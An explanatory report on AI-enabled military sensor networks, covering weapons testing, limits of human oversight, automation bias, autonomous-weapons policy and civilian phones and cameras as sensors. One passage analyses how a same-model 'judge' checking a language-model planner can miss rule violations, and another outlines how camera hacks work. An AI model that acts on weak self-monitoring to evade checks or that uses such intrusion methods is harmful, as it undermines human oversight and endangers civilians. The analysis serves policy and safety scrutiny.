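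The number of programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Some had finished testing, and others had merged or ended, so the cuts don't explain the whole drop. In February 2026 the office oversaw 15 of about 110 programmes on a faster purchasing route, and its staff feared that the services could use this route to avoid tests.

GAO found a higher risk of fielding weapons with undocumented flaws, but no confirmed case of this happening. The lack of confirmed cases is only mildly reassuring, since flaws are harder to confirm when fewer people look for them.

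Hegseth expected the reorganisation to save $300 million a year and said that the office's redundant work slowed the delivery of weapons. Jones (2025) welcomed the change in *After DOT&E* as a chance to reduce bureaucracy and focus on the office's legal duties. Former officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* agreed that it could speed up fielding, but said it might remove an independent check.

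Outsiders now have less evidence to judge by, because on 30 July 2026 the office removed 25 years of unclassified annual reports from public view, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The Pentagon argued that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered details into profiles of American weaknesses. This is a real risk for new reports, but adversaries have had years to copy the old ones. Warren and her colleagues replied that the law requires an unclassified version and asked the Pentagon to restore the reports.

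### Testing software that learns

The Pentagon's manual on AI-enabled and autonomous systems took effect in December 2024. Its main rules address problems that also appear in the trials of microphones, intrusion detectors and robots:

- Testers keep a separate set of test data that the developers never see. It includes unfamiliar situations as well as ones similar to the training data.
- They test the AI inside the complete system, together with the people who use it, and check whether users notice when it behaves unexpectedly.
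- They try to deceive it, for example with poisoned data.
- The programme's managers decide in advance which changes will require a new test.

The manual sets no minimum number of runs. It also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, until test methods for them mature. Smart glasses that let soldiers direct drones through AI agents would therefore fall at least partly outside it. The Department of Defense covers developmental testing in a separate guidebook, *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), and has issued another for autonomous systems (Department of Defense, 2025). According to GAO, the Pentagon planned to revise its general test policies by the end of 2026.

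Testing should continue after soldiers receive the system. The manual tells testers to watch for data drift, where incoming data no longer resembles the data used in training and testing, and to support ways of switching the system off or returning to an earlier version. Software can detect drift by comparing statistics, such as brightness, between new pictures and the training pictures. It would raise a warning after the first snow, but the warning wouldn't show whether the camera had started to miss vehicles.

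To find out how often the software misses a vehicle, people have to check a sample of the pictures in which it found nothing. If it missed a vehicle in one of every 1,000 such pictures, someone who checked 300 would find no mistake 74% of the time. Checking about 3,000 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. Edge processing makes this difficult, because the camera sends only the pictures in which the software found something. The camera would have to store some of the others until a soldier collected them or the radio had spare capacity.

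### Fielding first or testing first

Hegseth summed up the case for speed in a speech in November 2025: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." A device protects nobody while it is being tested, and the enemy may have changed tactics by the time it passes. This argument is strongest in Ukraine, where every month of delay can lead to deaths, while an army at peace loses much less by waiting.

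Wartime use also provides data that no test range has. Zvook's engineers needed recordings of real overflights to improve their software. Ukraine's ground robots make about 1,000 successful runs a day, so a fault that affects one run in 1,000 would turn up about once a day, while a test of 300 runs would probably miss it. But engineers learn from such faults only if someone records the failures, and Ukraine's reward system counts successes.

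Early fielding is therefore a good way to find frequent, visible failures, such as false alarms or robots stuck in mud, but it works badly when the network misses a drone, because nobody knows there is anything to report. It is also a poor way to find security flaws, since an intruder may stay hidden until a major battle. The US Army's memo on the NGC2 prototype identified such flaws before the system was in wide use. Testing before fielding can also show what happens when a shared generator fails, because testers can switch it off.

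How much testing a system needs before use depends largely on what a failure would do. If a $500 microphone fails, nearby ones may cover the gap, so an army can install a few hundred and improve them while they are in use. A fault in an armed robot can kill soldiers on its own side, and a flaw in a command network can expose every unit at once.

The two approaches can also be combined. GAO recommended involving testers from the start, testing in small steps and asking users for feedback throughout. The Pentagon accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. By August 2026 it had carried out none of them, according to the letter from Warren and her colleagues.

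Routine use can hide weaknesses that only a rare event exposes. Soldiers on the Gaza border dealt with disturbances at the fence, but these strained the defences far less than thousands of attackers at once. Four months before the attack, a brigade exercise had included a raid on an outpost near Nahal Oz, but the army never rehearsed an attack on the base itself. Even without testing the cameras, a surprise drill on a Saturday morning could have revealed that there was only one sentry and that the machine guns were locked away.

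## What human oversight can and cannot do

A person can approve every strike and still have little influence over what a network attacks. Suppose cameras and microphones register 10,000 moving objects in an hour. Software filters out most of them as animals, civilian cars or wind-blown branches, ranks the rest and shows an operator 40. The operator decides whether to attack those 40 but never sees the other 9,960.

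People influence these earlier stages mostly in advance. An engineer chooses the training data, a technician sets the detection threshold, and a commander marks the area to search. During the fight, the operator usually sees only the results, as in the Fort Knox trial.

When armies promise human control, they mostly mean that a person gives the final approval, as with the counter-drone turret at Project Sandhills 2.0, which needed human authorisation. Amar Marathe, who manages an experimental planning program at the US Army Research Laboratory, made a broader promise in DVIDS's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*, saying, "We are not replacing Soldiers with AI". Yet *Intelligent Autonomous Things on the Battlefield* (Kott and Stump, 2019), written at the same laboratory, repeated Kott's prediction that people would lose most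 direct control of intelligent machines. Both can be right, because a soldier can still decide whether to fire while software takes over nearly everything that leads up to that decision.

In some attacks, nobody approves the specific target. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. According to a New York Times investigation described in Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026), operators directed the drone towards the station, and its software picked the exact target, probably propane tanks. The evidence comes from Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and investigators who examined the wreckage.

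### Forty alerts an hour

If an operator receives 40 alerts an hour and needs two minutes to check each one, each hour's alerts take 80 minutes. The army can add a second operator, accept quicker checks or let software filter the alerts. A filter that removes half of them cuts the work to 40 minutes, which one person can manage.

Suppose that eight of the 40 alerts each hour are real and that the filter wrongly drops one of them. Even if the operator judged the remaining 20 perfectly, the network would still miss one target in eight, and nothing on the screen would show it. The software could also display two of the 20 dropped alerts each hour, chosen at random, which would add four minutes of work. The operator would then see a wrongly dropped alert about once every ten hours, usually too late to act on it, but would learn that the filter makes mistakes.

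Averages also don't show how bad the busiest periods get. If 20 alerts arrive within ten minutes, the last one waits nearly half an hour to be reviewed. A drone flying at 50 metres a second covers more than 80 kilometres in that time.

An operator also needs some spare time. Cummings and Guerlain (2007), in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, had 42 US Navy personnel redirect simulated missiles in flight towards new targets. Each participant oversaw 8, 12 or 16 missiles while doing other tasks. Performance and awareness of the situation dropped significantly with 16. The researchers suggested that performance declines markedly once people are busy more than 70% of the time. By this measure, spending 40 minutes of the hour (67%) on filtered alerts is barely acceptable. An operator checking all 40 alerts within the same limit would have 63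 seconds for each.

### How many robots one person can supervise

The number of robots one person can oversee depends mainly on how long each robot can work alone and how long it takes to help it. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) proposes a simple formula for this. If a robot works alone for N minutes and then needs I minutes of attention, one person can handle N/I + 1 robots. If each robot drives for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help, one person can handle ten. On rougher ground, each might drive for only four minutes and need two minutes of help, so one person could handle three. With continuous remote control, N is zero, so each robot needs its own driver, as most do in Ukraine.

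The formula gives an upper limit because it assumes that the robots need help one at a time. If jamming stops five robots at once and each needs two minutes of help, the last one waits eight minutes for help, possibly in the open. The formula also leaves out the time a person needs to remember what each robot was doing.

In *RoboLeader* (Chen, Barnes and Qu, 2010), participants looked for targets with four or eight simulated ground robots, and some participants had help from a software assistant that planned routes. They found significantly fewer targets with eight robots. The assistant cut mission times by about 13% but didn't significantly improve target detection. Automating route planning therefore doesn't necessarily free enough attention to improve the search.

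In a newer experiment, 13 soldiers operated a mixed air and ground formation in a two-week simulation against an opposing force controlled by people. The Army Research Laboratory presented the results on 30 September 2026. Military Times describes the formation as a crewed control vehicle, two robotic combat vehicles, a planned next-generation aircraft, and small drones that the vehicles and aircraft shared. The soldiers adapted quickly and developed effective ways to coordinate, and their ratings of their own workload stayed stable as the missions became more complex.

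This is encouraging for teams of that size, but it doesn't show that one soldier can supervise many robots, because the formation had 13 soldiers for a few large machines and some small drones. The stable workload ratings are also hard to interpret. Two weeks of practice could have offset the growing difficulty. People who feel overloaded may also check less, so their workload feels stable while they miss more. Counting missed threats and wrong approvals would help tell these explanations apart.

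The retired soldiers Rowland and Hester argue that a brigade can't use robots in large numbers if each one needs a soldier's constant control. They want soldiers to move from operating one machine to supervising several, and eventually to commanding whole formations. According to Military Times, another study by the Army Research Laboratory lists trust, communication, shared understanding and mental load as problems that still need research, and all four get worse when the radio link fails.

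### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can lead people to act on a false alert or to overlook a real target because the software reported nothing.

*Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007) reports an experiment in which eighteen people decided which targets to engage, with several kinds of computer support. Reliable support made them faster. When a usually reliable program made a mistake, it harmed their decisions more if it recommended an action than if it only organised the information. The researchers advised designers who can't guarantee reliable recommendations to give users the raw data and ways to examine it. Designers can't do this when the radio link can carry only alerts.

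In a larger experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public at no risk, so soldiers under fire might behave differently. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that a short introductory course makes operators more careful.

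An operator may have very little time to catch a system's mistake. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait and killed both crew members. The system had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The British inquiry found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly and trust the software. It also found other causes, including a failure in the equipment that should have identified the jet as friendly. The battery's crew decided to fire, but their training and the short time available gave them little chance of catching the mistake.

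Better software can make mistakes harder for an operator to catch. If an operator sees 20 alerts an hour and 5% are wrong, there is one wrong alert an hour. If 1% are wrong, there is one every five hours, and the operator gets less practice at spotting them. The number of mistakes still falls, but the army can't count on a person to catch most of those that remain.

### Giving machines an intention instead of a route

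The US Army has begun to extend mission command to robots by giving them a goal instead of detailed instructions. In a 2021 trial, Breaking Defense reported, the Army gave robotic vehicles an area to scout instead of the fixed waypoints they had followed the year before. The vehicles planned together how to search the area and report threats.

In August 2026 the Army Research Laboratory showed technology that lets soldiers direct teams of air and ground robots in ordinary language, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army Research Lab Demos AI & Soldier-Autonomous Teaming*. This saves time, but ordinary orders leave a lot unsaid. A soldier told to "watch the north gate" will probably leave if the building next to it catches fire. A robot may stay, or may leave too early for a reason the commander would reject. Marathe called communicating intent to machines a major scientific hurdle. His team's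 planning program, COA-GPT, therefore lets officers draw on a shared map. If a robot also displays its planned route before it moves, the officer can correct a misunderstanding in time.

Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration*, propose a language model that turns orders into tasks for devices and checks them against written rules. It works in several steps:

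1. A person gives an order, or a sensor reports an event.
2. A search program picks the three rules that best match the wording of the order.
3. The language model receives the order, these rules and data on the devices, such as positions and battery levels, and proposes a task.
4. A "judge" checks the proposal against the rules.
5. After the action, the judge uses new data from the devices to check whether the task was carried out.

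If someone orders all devices to the east gate, for example, the search program may find a rule that each gate needs at least one device. The model should then keep some devices at the other gates.

The researchers tested four language models in a simulation of a military checkpoint with four gates. The scenarios included unknown vehicles, gaps in coverage, several events at once and orders that broke the rules. All four ran on an ordinary computer without a graphics processor. The smallest, Gemma-2B, did best, with a 100% success rate and a delay of 4.17 seconds. That delay is short enough for sending a robot to a gate but too long for intercepting a rocket.

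The perfect score applies only to scenarios the researchers wrote, and a harder test could expose two weaknesses in the design. One is that the search for rules depends partly on shared keywords. The order "Send a drone to monitor the north gate" and the rule "A drone must continuously monitor the north gate checkpoint" share four of seven keywords, which gives a score of 0.57. The rule "Keep aircraft away from the hospital" shares none with the order and scores zero, even if the hospital is beside the north gate. If three other rules match better, the search doesn't pass this one to the model.

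The other weakness is the judge, which Solanki and colleagues call independent. It is the same language model with a different prompt, so it may share the planner's mistakes. Suppose the planner breaks a rule in 50 of 1,000 orders. A judge that misses a tenth of these violations lets five through. If it shares many of the planner's mistakes and misses half, it lets 25 through. Ordinary program code is safer for limits that an army can define exactly, such as a boundary that a robot must not cross. A person should decide whether a crowd near the gate is hostile, because that judgment is much harder to write as code.

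### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't require a person to approve every shot, though people often read it that way. In 2018 the US government told the UN talks in Geneva that human judgement meant broader involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon.

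The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The definition includes weapons that a person watches and can stop. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, but its software may find, track and rank the candidates. A person choosing from a short list compiled by software therefore satisfies the definition of operator control.

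Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. Supervised systems that protect uncrewed vehicles are also exempt if they attack equipment and not people. The drone analyst Zachary Kallenborn, quoted in Breaking Defense, thought this exemption made it easier to develop an armed robot dog.

Outsiders can't tell how strictly Pentagon officials apply their reviews of lethal autonomous weapons. The officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

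The directive is also due to change. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. Commanders at every level remain personally accountable for meeting the memorandum's obligations, according to a summary by Small Wars Journal (2026). A week after the memorandum, US Senator Gallego (2026) asked Defense Secretary Hegseth how the new version would prevent attacks on American troops and harm to civilians. He also asked about targeting recommendations from AI software, which can contribute to such an attack even when a person fires. He warned that adversaries might cause an incident with a hastily fielded weapon to turn an American ally against US bases.

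The 90 days ended on 3 September. No new edition is publicly known as of December 2026, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to the rules. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues that the update should tighten the definitions because people routinely confuse the categories.

### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether international law would prohibit a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. The United States hasn't joined the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

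A Pentagon memorandum on counter-drone weapons calls for these reviews to be completed generally within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, and for offices to share completed reviews, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Ten days may be enough for a new gun that resembles an old one, but it is short for software whose behaviour depends on its training data. The lawyers would also need to know which later updates require a new review.

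### The Geneva conference of November 2026

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. States have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines and incendiary weapons and ban blinding lasers. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, noted in March that states in the talks had not agreed on a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. In September government experts reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument but did not settle its legal status.

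The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November and ended early on 21 November. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed formal treaty negotiations. Around 100 of the 128 member states wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Any member can block a decision, so the majority wasn't enough. The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reported that Russia's procedural objections also forced the cancellation of several meetings.

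The states gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity to start treaty negotiations, noting that 163 states had supported a call for them in a UN General Assembly committee the month before. The mandate goes further than an agreement to keep talking, but it does not commit any state to a ban.

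In the meantime, existing law requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take feasible precautions, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains. The United States has long argued that these rules are sufficient. The Red Cross says they are hard to follow with a weapon whose effects nobody can predict or limit well. It wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people.

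### Do the rules cover unarmed sensors and robots?

Mostly they don't. The directive excludes unarmed platforms, and the drafts that the Geneva experts discussed in 2024 and 2025 covered only systems that can engage a target without human intervention. The Red Cross also doesn't necessarily count a system as an autonomous weapon if it uses AI only for navigation or intelligence analysis, according to Outlook India. In practice, the status of common parts of an IoBT is probably as follows:

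| Part of the network | Directive 3000.09 | Geneva drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Microphone that sends alerts to a gun crew | Not covered | Not covered |
| Unarmed robot that scouts or lays sensors | Not covered | Not covered |
| Software that ranks targets for an operator | Covered as part of a semi-autonomous weapon, without senior review | Not covered if a person selects the target |
| Remotely controlled robot with a machine gun | Covered if it has autonomous or semi-autonomous functions | Not covered |
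| Drone that selects and attacks a target by itself | Covered, usually with senior review | Covered |

Whether a device counts as part of an autonomous weapon can depend on what it is connected to. If a microphone network sends positions directly to a gun that fires by itself, the microphones are arguably part of an autonomous weapon. The Geneva drafts allow for this because their definition describes an integrated combination of weapons and other technical components. If a soldier has to approve each shot, the same microphones fall outside the definition, even if the soldier approves every one.

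*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends treating the whole kill chain, from detection to attack, as a weapon system. Reviewers could then check whether a filter hides civilians from the operator, which they might miss if they examined only the gun. But the task would be large, because a big network changes every day as devices join and leave, and reviewers would have to decide which changes matter. They could start with the software that selects and ranks targets, since a mistake there can affect every strike.

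The law of war applies to each attack, whatever the status of the sensors. A commander who orders a strike has to take feasible steps to verify the target, even when the alert came from an unarmed microphone.

### Is approval the same as control?

Those who consider human approval a real safeguard can point out that commanders have always relied on other people's reports. An artillery officer rarely sees the target and has to trust an observer, who may be tired, frightened or wrong. Software can give the officer several independent readings and a record of their sources. If it also handles routine work, people may have more time for doubtful cases. A person who approves a strike remains answerable for it and so has a reason to be careful.

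Critics reply that armies tend to use the time they save to attack more targets. Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute, warned in October 2026 that AI lets forces strike an unprecedented number of targets each day and is "on track to crowding out human decision-making" (dpa-AFX, *AI On Track To 'crowd Out' Human Decision-making In Warfare*).

Accounts of the best-known example differ on how carefully people checked each target. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 quoted anonymous Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a program that they said marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man, although they knew the program was wrong about 10% of the time. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for comparing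 intelligence sources and said its analysts had to examine each target independently.

The rules on human approval treat an operator who catches half of a program's errors the same as one who catches a tenth of them. Suppose a program proposes 100 targets, ten of them wrong, and neither operator rejects any of the right ones. The first operator rejects five wrong targets, which leaves five mistakes among 95 strikes. The second rejects one, which leaves nine among 99, an error rate of about 9%, compared with 10% with no approval at all.

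An army could test whether its operators check targets before approving them by mixing known false targets into the alerts during an exercise. Some airport scanners do something similar, inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images to test whether staff are paying attention. Eye tracking could also record whether an operator looked at the original picture before approving a strike. *Eyes on the Mission* (2026) uses eye tracking for a decision aid in a simulated convoy mission, in which one commander oversees three simulated operators and three drones. But to reject a false target, an operator also needs time, a source of information other than the software that proposed it, and superiors who accept a refusal.

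## Civilian phones and cameras as military sensors

A city is already full of cameras, phones and wireless networks when an army arrives. Stephen Russell, then head of the Army Research Laboratory's battlefield information processing branch, told the defence news site C4ISRNET that the IoBT must use three kinds of network. Blue networks are secure and belong to the military. Gray networks are often civilian, and the army doesn't know how far it can trust them. Red networks belong to the enemy.

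Kott and colleagues expected a brigade in a very large city to use civilian, or "gray", networks because these would give it far more devices and radio channels than it could bring along. With so many sensors close together, one being unavailable would hardly matter. The researchers also wanted the network to identify and predict the intentions of people in the area, including neutral civilians. But the enemy would be connected to the same civilian devices, so each side could attack the other through them.

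An army can use some civilian sensors without access to anyone's device. For example, analysts use NASA's published satellite data on fires to estimate how much artillery is firing in Ukraine, as Ryan points out in *Transforming War with Meshed Civil-Military Sensor Networks (I)*. More often, the data comes from phone owners who send it or from hacked cameras.

### Reporting missiles by phone

In October 2022 Ukraine's military intelligence agency announced ePPO, an app for reporting missiles, drones and enemy aircraft, according to Mezha's *ePPO, a mobile application for informing about cruise missiles and kamikaze drones* (2022). A user taps a picture of the object, points the phone towards it and sends the coordinates, according to DroneDJ. The data goes to Ukraine's air defence forces. Users take part knowingly, since they install the app for this purpose and log in through Diia, the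 state's online service.

One phone gives only the direction of an object, but two users a few kilometres apart can give its position. A phone pointed 10 degrees off will miss an object 3 kilometres away by about 530 metres, which is still close enough to tell a gun crew where to look.

The ePPO app is most useful against low-flying missiles that hills block from radar, according to Ukrinform's *EPPO app helps Ukraine close sky by 80%*. The 80% in the title comes from Ukraine's defence ministry and could refer to territory, targets reported or targets shot down, so it is a poor measure of the app's value. In November 2024 Deputy Defence Minister Kateryna Chernohorenko said that a report reached air defence officers' maps in two to seven seconds and that the app had 200,000 active users, according to Babel's *The "ePPO" application helps to close the Ukrainian sky by 80%*. The app has about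 14 active users for every Sky Fortress microphone, but many users live in the same towns and are asleep during night raids.

### Hacked cameras in Kyiv, Tehran and the Netherlands

Russian hackers took over two residents' cameras before a missile attack on Kyiv on 2 January 2024, according to Ukraine's security service, the SBU. One owner used a balcony camera to watch the area around an apartment building, and the hackers made it stream to YouTube. The other camera covered a car park. The SBU said the cameras showed air defences and critical infrastructure and that Russia used the footage to aid the attack, SecurityWeek reported. The owners presumably didn't know their cameras had been hacked. The SBU is the only source for the link to the attack, and outsiders can't tell whether the footage changed where any missile landed.

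Israel used hacked street cameras in Tehran to help track Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, before killing him on 28 February 2026. *Iran built a vast camera network to control dissent* (Kang and Mednick, 2026) attributes this to two anonymous sources, one an intelligence official. One source said Israel had hacked almost all of the city's traffic cameras for years and sent the data to its own servers. At least one camera showed where people parked near the leadership compound. Algorithms helped work out where people lived, which routes they took to work and who protected them.

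In September 2025, a senior member of Iran's parliament had warned that all the cameras at Tehran's intersections, which the state had installed, were "in the hands of Israel". The drivers and pedestrians in the footage had no control over the cameras.

At least one Russian intelligence service hacks cameras in Ukraine, the Netherlands and other EU and NATO countries to look for military vehicles and their cargo, according to *Russische statelijke actoren compromitteren IP-camera's in Europa voor militaire doeleinden* (2026), an advisory published in July by the Dutch intelligence services AIVD and MIVD. In Ukraine, the Russian service uses some of the footage to attack soldiers and equipment. The Dutch services had not seen it use footage for attacks elsewhere. The cameras belonged to private users such as companies, and the Dutch services warned organisations with cameras on Dutch military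 routes, according to Blik op Nieuws' *Nederland doelwit van Russische spionageoperatie via IP-camera’s*.

Hackers use simple methods: they search the internet for cameras, identify the brand and try default passwords or known flaws in old software. Watching the footage used to be harder. A thousand cameras produce 24,000 hours of video a day, which would take 3,000 people to watch, each following one camera for an eight-hour shift. Image recognition can now pick out the few minutes that show a military truck.

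Camera owners may discover a hack only by accident. An Israeli poultry farmer noticed that the app for the camera outside his chicken coop had switched to Arabic, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Video cameras are everywhere—and now they are being hacked for war*. The camera also had a view of Israeli forces near the Lebanese border. Israel's cyber directorate says Iran-linked groups hacked more than 250 sensitive cameras in the country in 2026.

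### When a civilian who sends a report loses protection

Civilians are protected from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities", under Article 51(3) of Additional Protocol I. The treaty doesn't define direct participation. In 2009 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published guidance with three tests, all of which an act must meet:

- Harm: the act is likely to damage one side's military operations, or to kill, injure or destroy protected people or objects.
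- Direct causation: the act causes that harm directly or is an integral part of a joint operation that does.
- Belligerent nexus: the purpose of the act is to support one side against the other.

A report through ePPO can meet all three criteria for direct participation in hostilities. It can help a crew shoot down a missile, the crew may act on it within seconds, and the app exists to help Ukraine's forces. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian in a restaurant who phones targeting information to an attacking air force, and says this would probably be direct participation.

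However, the ICRC's guidance exempts people who defend themselves or others against an unlawful attack, and a strike aimed at an apartment block is unlawful. Someone who sees a missile pass overhead, though, usually can't tell whether it is heading for apartments or a barracks. Causation is also less clear if the air force already had the missile on radar and the report made no difference.

Michael Schmitt, an American professor of the law of war, accepts the three tests but disagrees with some of the ways the ICRC applies them. In the Lieber Institute's *Using Cellphones to Gather and Transmit Military Information, A Postscript* (2022), he compares ePPO with two other uses of phones. Sentry, an app used in Syria, turned people's sightings of aircraft into air raid warnings for civilians and rescue workers. Premise, a data company, paid people in 43 countries for tasks such as taking photographs.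 In 2019 it suggested to a US special operations force in Afghanistan that its network could covertly monitor phone masts and Wi-Fi signals. The people collecting the data might not have known its purpose.

| What the civilian does | Direct participation, according to Schmitt? |
|---|---|
| Reports a missile to the armed forces through ePPO | Sometimes |
| Warns other civilians through Sentry | No, even if soldiers also hear the warning |
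| Uses Sentry to warn soldiers | Yes |
| Collects military data with no reason to know its purpose | No |
| Collects the same data and knows, or should know, its purpose | Yes, if it also meets the tests of harm and causation |

By the same reasoning, the owner of a hacked camera who knows nothing about the intrusion stays protected.

Other lawyers think the law protects users of such apps more broadly. An article on Practice Source argues that people who report through e-Enemy, a Ukrainian chatbot for reporting missiles and troop movements, take a direct part in hostilities only in exceptional cases. Opinio Juris' *Military Information Sharing by Ukrainian Citizens in the Digital Environment* (2022) notes that the ICRC's guidance is "not settled law", so it can't resolve the dispute.

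Lawyers also disagree about what an attacker may do to someone who does take part. The ICRC says force must not exceed what is necessary, so if the person in the restaurant is in an area the attacker firmly controls, soldiers may have to arrest them. W. Hays Parks, a former Pentagon lawyer who attended the ICRC's expert meetings, rejected this part of the guidance in 2010, arguing that the law of war allows soldiers to attack a lawful target without first trying to capture it.

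According to Schmitt, an attacker who bombs another military target need not count harm to civilians who are taking a direct part in hostilities at that moment. The attacker must still count harm to a family standing around someone who is sending a report.

### Lives saved and the danger to those who report

A soldier who sees someone holding a phone usually can't tell whether that person is reporting a tank or calling a relative. Under Additional Protocol I, the person counts as a civilian in case of doubt. Schmitt thinks an attacker can overcome this presumption with enough evidence, and that the amount needed depends on the circumstances.

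Soldiers may ignore the rule altogether. *Smart Tactics or Risky Behaviour* (2023), by the Dutch think tank HCSS, cites a Russian defector who said his unit in Bucha had orders to kill anyone who shared its position. "If someone had a phone – we were allowed to shoot them," he said. This is one man's account, and HCSS mentions the possibility that Russia planted it. If the account is true, the order was plainly illegal, because owning a phone is not direct participation in hostilities. Russian troops left Bucha about seven months before ePPO came out, so people there were in danger even without the app.

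Phone reports could help stop many drones even if they raised the interception rate only slightly. Russia launched 4,442 long-range drones at Ukraine in January 2026, and Ukraine intercepted 83% of them, according to the German foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung. An interception rate one percentage point higher would have stopped about 44 more drones that month. There is no public count of interceptions that began with a phone report, so the number of lives ePPO has saved is unknown.

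Whether reporting is worth the risk depends mainly on where the user is. Someone in Kyiv who reports a passing drone adds little to the danger they already face, because Russia could hardly locate one phone user there and hit them with a missile in time. In an occupied village, soldiers can search the phone at a checkpoint, and a report about their positions could get its owner killed. Asking people to report missiles far from the front is therefore much easier to justify than asking people under occupation to report troops. A phone report is also less useful where microphones already cover the drone's route.

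### When a phone mast or camera becomes a target

Under Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or disabling it offers a definite military advantage at the time. A phone mast that carries reports to air defence crews can meet the first condition, but destroying it may offer no definite advantage if neighbouring masts would immediately take over its traffic.

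A street camera that sends video to an army can become a target in the same way. If the enemy has hacked the camera, its owner's army might also be entitled to destroy it, but disconnecting it would be better. An attacker has to assess each object separately, so a few military cameras in a city district don't allow an army to bomb the whole district as if it were one target.

Even when a mast is a lawful target, the attacker must call off the strike if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. People who lose their phone signal can't call an ambulance and may miss warnings from Air Alert, a Ukrainian app that has 6.6 million active users according to dev.ua's *The Air Alert app has been downloaded 46 million times*. Lawyers disagree about which of these indirect effects an attacker has to count, and the ICRC wants to include all that are reasonably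 foreseeable.

The attacker must also take feasible precautions, such as checking that the army still uses the mast and choosing the method that harms civilians least. Jamming the mast for an hour may be enough. If the attack may affect civilians, the attacker must warn them unless circumstances don't permit it.

The defender must also, as far as feasible, keep military objectives away from densely populated areas and protect civilians from the effects of attacks. No treaty expressly forbids a government from asking civilians for reports, but a government could tell them about the legal risk and keep reporting separate from warnings. Babel reports that ePPO also warns users when something is flying towards them, so people who installed it only for the warnings have the same app on their phones as people who report missiles.

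Changing a password can be enough to protect a camera. AIVD and MIVD also advise owners to take cameras off the open internet and point them away from transport routes. The SBU has secured, turned or blocked about 40,000 cameras since 2022, according to The Wall Street Journal, up from about 10,000 by January 2024. Some Gulf states ban people from filming Iranian strikes, and the United Arab Emirates has arrested dozens for sharing videos. Such a ban can deny the enemy useful footage, but it also stops residents from documenting what happened. Kang and Mednick quote an academic in Qatar who says it partly serves to protect the country's reputation.

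### What remains after the fighting

Cameras installed for one purpose often end up serving another. Iran put up tens of thousands in Tehran in response to protests, and it uses subway cameras with facial recognition to identify women who don't wear the mandatory headscarf. Israel then used the capital's cameras for targeting. A government that installs cameras to help fight an invader could use them against its own protesters after the war. Microphones that detect drones could record conversations if someone changed their software.

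Old supply contracts carry a similar risk. A Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty investigation found that thousands of surveillance cameras in Ukraine may have been sending footage to Russian intelligence, according to the Kyiv Independent's *SBU blocks surveillance cameras hacked by Russians to spy on targets*.

Stored reports may be more dangerous than the equipment, because a list of who reported what, and from where, would help an occupying army find the people who had worked against it. The air force needs a drone's position for only a few minutes, so it could delete the sender's name soon afterwards. But investigators may need the original reports to establish who fired a missile at a hospital. They could keep the time, place and type of missile, and store the names separately under stricter protection.

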